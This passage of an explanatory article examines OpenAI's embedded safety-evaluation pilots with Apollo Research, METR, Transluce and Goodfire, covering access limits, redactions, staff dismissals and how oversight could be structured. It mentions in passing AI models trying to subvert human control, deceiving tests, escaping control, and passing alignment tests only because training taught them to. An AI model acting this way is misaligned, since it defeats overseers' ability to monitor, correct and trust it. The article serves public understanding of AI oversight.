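OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November, under heavy political pressure. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The table lists each organisation's job. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

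| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
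| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with selected tests and past transcripts | One report, on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

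Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, was due to start a six-week pilot in early December, and it and OpenAI intend to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

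That committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. A similar arrangement for METR's November report would have let a group with some oversight responsibility check the public version against the full one. But the committee is part of the foundation's board, and so still part of the OpenAI group. A government institute with staff who can read the technical evidence would be more independent.

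The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. METR's work at Anthropic showed an acceleration mainly because it included unreleased models, and the trend would have been much less clear in a report limited to public ones. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception only in an unreleased model, the committee will find out but the public won't.

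### Whether the pilots keep Altman's promise

OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible. But they provide far less than the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She explains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find out what they are missing. Her count fits OpenAI's descriptions of the pilots, in which OpenAI mentions researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce. Access to Slack matters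 too, because messages between colleagues can contain worries that employees wouldn't raise in an arranged interview.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

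Some of this is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken and a company should be able to correct errors. But under these rules, an employee can't safely report a problem without the company's knowledge. In October, METR had asked for private staff interviews for much the same reason.

METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at OpenAI, including internal incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but the first phase of its assignment covers only one training run. Mowshowitz adds in his newsletter, thezvi, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Still, he considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and is glad that OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily.

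OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These are fair reasons to start with a limited pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September, when the lack of standards was just as obvious.

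### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers before it announced the pilots. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for both outside evaluators. Mowshowitz summarises the stated grounds as some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

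The three former employees regard the pilots as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said nobody could give him a good answer when he asked why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

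The dismissed employees have reason to be angry with OpenAI, so their view of its motives deserves some caution. But their description of the evaluators' access matches the evaluators' own. OpenAI may have been right to dismiss the employees, since no company can let each staff member decide which secrets to share, but the public doesn't have the evidence to judge. Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more guarded with evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that effect by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell an embedded evaluator without asking permission.

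### Publishing evidence or certifying claims

Cotra thinks it is premature to assume, as much of the debate does, that embedded evaluators will work like auditors, who check whether a company's statements are true. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them.

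She would rather have outside evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. A company could learn in detail how a competitor monitors its agents and try the method itself. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could help debate safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one and present its approval as proof of safety.

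The last argument is especially persuasive for policy institutions. A minister who receives a certificate has to trust whoever signed it, but an adviser who can read the evidence may find a mistake, as METR did when it read Anthropic's staff survey. Certification is more useful when a regulator eventually has to decide whether a company may proceed, because 100 pages of evidence can have several plausible interpretations. Cotra accepts that the industry will need enforceable standards. She disagrees with advocates of auditing mainly about whether those standards should come first.

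Cotra wants AI companies to learn from each other's published evidence, but McCandlish defends the redactions because he fears companies will learn from each other how to speed up research. Both can be right, depending on the evidence. The public gains if Google copies Anthropic's method of monitoring agents, but the danger may grow if it copies whatever doubled Anthropic's pace. It is therefore better to publish full accounts of incidents and safeguards than of what speeds up research, although a detailed account of a safeguard can also help someone trying to defeat it.

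For the more dangerous subjects, a small group of outside scientists could read the full report under confidentiality rules and publish a statement on whether they agree with the evaluator. Mowshowitz goes further and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could get the evidence through a subpoena, but they would need their own technical staff to understand it.

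### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is fairly easy to achieve. METR, for example, accepts no payment for its evaluations. Transluce, too, is working at OpenAI without pay, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace.

The operational part is much harder. METR relies on free model access, and it can't study unreleased models unless a company agrees. Its admissions about the *Frontier Risk Report* show that this dependence affects its judgement about what to publish. If Anthropic applied its own standard strictly, it would have to reject most organisations with experience of this work, including METR.

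Older personal and financial ties also connect METR to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent organisation. Holden Karnofsky, who had defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, was then its co-chief executive, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. These ties are not evidence that METR has favoured Anthropic, and METR's two November publications were unflattering. But a government that wanted an evaluator with no connection to the company would have very few to choose from.

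OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests that it values its independence. Yet its work at OpenAI mainly serves the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as outside oversight would be misleading. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which in other industries usually stop people from moving straight between an inspector and the firm it inspects.

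The power to choose the evaluator probably matters more than payment, though payment gets much of the attention. Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Krell objected that big banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. The more important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, limit them to a six-week pilot or dismiss them.

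The comparison favours the AI companies on disclosure. American bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, while METR could tell the public that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. Examiners don't need to publish because the regulator can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it influences the company mainly by publishing, and every redaction reduces that influence.

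Governments could adopt the useful part of the banking model without creating a full regulator. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could assign the evaluators, set their minimum access and receive the unredacted reports. Companies could still protect genuine secrets, but evaluators could publish unwelcome findings without worrying about whether the company would invite them back.
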